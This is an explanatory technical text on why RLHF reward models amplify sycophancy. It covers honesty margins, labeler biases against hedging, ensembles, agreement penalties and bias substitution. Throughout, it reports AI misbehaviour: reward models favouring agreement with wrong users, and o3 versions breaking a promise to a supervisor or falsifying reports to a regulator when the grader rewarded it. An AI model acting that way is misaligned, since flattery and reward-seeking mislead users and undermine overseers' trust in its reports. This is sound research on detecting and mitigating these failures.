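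The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users was a weak check because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. Training on those ratings should raise them even if the answers become less honest, so the trial had the same error as the reward.

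### Measuring the margin on matched answers

A developer can look for a negative margin before training by giving the reward model honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt and comparing the scores. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) did this with factual questions. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored all the answers.

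The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The rate was similar across several question sets and reward model designs. Answers written to a specification may also differ in length or tone, so agreement alone may not explain the gap.

The measured gap predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall under best-of-N sampling, in which Shapira and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where endorsement had the higher average score, and less likely on the other prompts.

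A developer who looks only at the average margin could miss the prompts on which the reward model favors the dishonest answer. Suppose the honest answer scores 1 point higher on 65 percent of prompts and 1 point lower on the other 35 percent, for an average margin of 0.3 in favor of honesty. Before training, the model endorses false claims 10 percent of the time on every prompt. By the earlier formula for the odds under a KL penalty, training with β = 0.5 cuts that rate to 1.5 percent on the first group but raises it to 45 percent on the second. The overall rate rises from 10 to 17 percent because the rate could fall by at most 10 percentage points on the first group but could rise by up to 90 on the second.

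With a stronger penalty of β = 2, the overall rate would fall slightly, to 9.5 percent. The average margin is therefore a better guide under weak training pressure than under strong pressure. A developer needs to know how many prompts have a negative margin and how large those negative margins are relative to β, because the units of a reward model's score mean little on their own.

### The condition for amplification

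Shapira and colleagues also derive exactly when training makes a model more sycophantic. Take one prompt that contains a false claim, and let p be the reference model's probability of endorsing it. By the KL formula, training weights each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its reward. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty's strength.) Let M₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's endorsing answers and M₀ the average over its correcting ones. At the optimum, the probability of endorsing the claim changes by

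p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀)/(pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀).

Every factor except M₁ − M₀ is positive, so sycophancy increases exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If the reference model almost never endorses the claim, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so training has little sycophancy to amplify.

When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the condition is that endorsing answers have the higher average reward. When β is small, a few very high scores can dominate the average of e^(r/β). Suppose every correction scores 1, 95 percent of endorsements score 0, and the other 5 percent, which are unusually charming, score 3. Honesty's margin is then 0.85 over the average endorsement, but corrections score 2 below the best endorsements.

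| | M₁ (endorsing) | M₀ (correcting) | Effect on the odds of endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | fall by 28 percent |
| β = 0.5 | 21.1 | 7.4 | almost triple |

The same reward model makes the language model more honest under one penalty but less honest under a weaker one. A developer who compared only average scores on matched answers would miss this, so they should also compare the highest scores.

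### Where the preference for agreement comes from

The simulated labelers in the lie-detector experiments choose between answers by a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues show that if real labelers choose the same way, a reward learned from their choices favors endorsement on average exactly when the log-odds of preferring an endorsement to a correction are positive on average.

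Because the condition averages log-odds, strong preferences count for more than they would in a simple tally of votes. Suppose labelers choose the endorsement 60 percent of the time in 90 percent of the pairs, but only 1 percent of the time in the other 10 percent. Endorsements then win 54 percent of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favors correction.

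In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, because that person may believe any mistake in the prompt.

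A larger study found a weaker and less even preference. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied it to three collections of human choices:

| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
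|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers in the role of users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right. But on false claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3 points in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. We would expect roughly this pattern if people judge answers to their own questions more leniently, although the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

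Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even justified agreement can mislead a reward model. If most users in the data are right, the reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, even with users who are wrong.

Language model judges can introduce the same bias through their instructions. The researchers searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead a judge to favor sycophantic answers. They then used GRPO to train a small Llama model against scoring instructions that either emphasized or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasized the value than when they suppressed it. Emphasizing randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

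### Agreement, hedging and confidence in recent reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions that each model had judged correctly when the user expressed no opinion. They added a user's suggestion, either right or wrong, and checked which answer got the highest reward.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a right user |
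|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal reward model would score 0 percent in the first column and 100 percent in the second. Skywork-Llama-8B led a standard ranking of reward models at the time, yet its margin for the right answer was negative on almost a third of these questions. It could answer these questions, so the user's suggestion caused the errors.

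Reward models also penalized expressions of doubt. Fein and colleagues compared plain answers with the same answers preceded by a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Every reward model they tested tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge. When only the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 percent. A language model that doubts its answer therefore tends to get a lower reward if it says so.

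In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with numerical confidence. They attached either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to identical answers. The reward models consistently favored the high-confidence version, even when labelers had rejected the answer.

They tried two remedies. The first trains the reward model further, on matched pairs, to prefer high confidence on answers that labelers chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer. If the answer then scores R, the average recent score is A and the stated confidence is s, the final reward is

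R + 2(R − A)(s − 0.5).

Both remedies reduced calibration error compared with ordinary training, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved. On grade-school math problems, for example, the first remedy reduced a Llama model's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7.

However, the second remedy isn't a proper scoring rule. The reward is linear in s, so the expected reward is highest at full confidence if the answer's expected score is above average, and at zero confidence if it is below. Unlike the calibrated confidence rewards described earlier, this formula gives a model that is 70 percent sure no incentive to report 70 percent. It also ties confidence to the reward model's score for the answer, which may not match whether the answer is right.

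### When the model learns what its grader wants

These calculations assume that training gradually reinforces whatever behavior earns more reward. A model could also form a general idea of what its grader rewards and act on it directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. Like an evaluation simulator, a reward-seeking model is hard to detect because it behaves as its developer intended whenever the grader rewards that behavior.

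The researchers tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and the developer or users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the copies behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preference the model follows. Documents describing only the grader's preference would not show this, because the model might infer that users want the same thing.

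They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, they asked the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
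|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator, the late version's behavior also depended much more on the grader's supposed wishes. On neutral coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model's preference for the grader's side grew during the run, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. Its preferences between other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, changed much less.

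The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues examined other explanations, including the possibility that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the change. The method mostly worked on models deliberately trained to please one party, though a model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

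These results suggest that relying on a small honesty margin is risky. As with a small J, a margin of −0.01 on a few prompts may hardly affect what a model learns by ordinary trial and error. But a reward-seeking model that has worked out which answer its grader prefers could act on that knowledge immediately, including on prompts that never appeared in training. A small positive margin would be just as fragile, since the model would stay honest only while it believed that honesty earned more reward. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the documents described strong preferences and the researchers didn't vary the size of the reward.

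### Margin terms in the reward model's loss

A developer can try to build a larger margin into the reward model itself. Reward models usually learn by minimizing −ln σ(d), where d is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one and σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, describe a version with a margin term m:

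loss = −ln σ(d − m).

With a margin term in the loss, the reward model has to score the preferred answer further above the rejected one to reach the same loss. The term widens whatever gap the labels support, but it can't reverse the gap's direction. Suppose 60 percent of labelers prefer an honest correction to a flattering answer. Without a margin term, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.41 in favor of honesty, and with a margin of m = 1 it grows to 0.73. If 60 percent prefer the flattery instead, the same term increases the gap against honesty from 0.41 to 0.73.

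Some developers instead weight each preference by its strength. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme that multiplies the loss by 1 if the preferred answer is slightly better, 3 if it is better and 10 if it is much better. This can reverse a negative margin. If 60 percent of labelers find the flattery slightly better and 40 percent find the correction much better, the weighted odds favor the correction by 0.4 × 10 to 0.6 × 1, which gives a gap of 1.9 in favor of honesty. But the weighting would hurt honesty if the people who dislike being corrected feel more strongly.

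People also rate the strength of their preferences inconsistently, so Chittepu and colleagues show labelers two preferences and ask which is stronger. They then require the reward gap for the stronger preference to be at least as large as the gap for the weaker one. They built this into direct preference optimization and tested it on a general preference dataset. One version was about 8 percentage points more accurate than the nearest alternative at predicting which answer labelers preferred. The gain came from weak preferences, while accuracy on strong ones fell, and this tradeoff can make the model's own answers worse. The experiments measured general quality rather than honesty.

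Better labels address the problem more directly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for features that a reward model wrongly favors, then has GPT-4o add one of them to the rejected answer in a pair without changing the answer's substance. Training on such pairs teaches the reward model that the feature doesn't make an answer better. This training improved three reward models' scores on tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability.

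### Why ensembles share the same errors

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. A cautious developer might use the lowest score, so that an answer has to satisfy every member. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining scores are limits or approximations of one formula,

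combined reward = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. When β is very large, this is the ordinary average, and when β is close to zero, it is the lowest score.

Suppose five reward models all give an honest answer a score of 2, while four give a flattering answer 3 and the fifth gives it −1. A plain average favors the flattering answer, 2.2 to 2. With β = 1, the formula gives the flattering answer only 0.54, so the honest one scores higher. But if all five models give the flattering answer 3, every version of the formula also gives it 3, because an ensemble can correct a mistake only if its members disagree about it.

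If the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested made independent errors, all five would favor agreeing with the same wrong user only about 1 percent of the time. Independence is unlikely, though, because three of the models share a training method. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but didn't end it, because all their members shared some mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise warns that different models or random seeds don't guarantee different errors on the answers that training produces.

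### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever the model endorses a false claim. If M₁ is larger than M₀, the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy on that prompt is

λ = β ln(M₁/M₀),

and otherwise no penalty is needed. They prove that, among all models that are no more sycophantic than the reference model, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary training.

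In the example with the charming endorsements and β = 0.5, a penalty of 0.53 returns the model to its original rate of endorsement. But the best endorsement still earns 2.47, compared with 1 for a correction, so the honesty margin is still negative, at −1.47. A developer who wanted a positive margin over every endorsement would need a penalty above 2, which would cut the odds of endorsement to about a nineteenth of the reference model's.

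Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also describes a single penalty for all prompts with false claims. This penalty is set to keep sycophancy from increasing on average, though it could still increase on some prompts. The developer also has to know which claims are false, since penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

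Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their correction. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement, read from a model's activations, from the reward. But when Fein and colleagues tried to remove the activity associated with agreement from their reward models, they couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The same technique worked much better for the bias against hedging. Agreement is also easy to disguise, for instance by leaving out an objection, so a model under training might learn to agree in ways that the measure misses.

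*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) avoids the need for a detector by scoring a group of the model's own answers against one another. It uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a relative of peer prediction that rewards answers for being more common than the group predicted. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, an honest answer scores strictly higher than a sycophantic one in a large enough group, but it doesn't prove that training will make the model honest.

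### When a fix creates another bias

Removing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and, in some runs, subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Without the penalty, training did not change the model's stated confidence or its accuracy on trivia questions. The table compares those runs with runs under the heaviest penalty, 8 points per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

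| | No length penalty | Heaviest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the fix a success. One likely reason for the higher confidence is that hedging makes answers longer. With a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, a ten-token expression of doubt lowers the score by 0.8 points, in addition to anything the reward model already deducts for hedging.

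Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful fix from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. As with a grader's J, the outcome also depends on which answers the language model tends to give. Matched pairs can reveal a negative margin in a reward model, but after a fix the developer also has to examine the answers the language model gives when trained on the corrected reward.

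The researchers recommend testing a corrected reward model with best-of-N or a short training run, using at least two different starting models, and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. None of the 30 published fixes they reviewed had enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without creating another. Their recommended test would detect changes only in the features the developer chose to measure.
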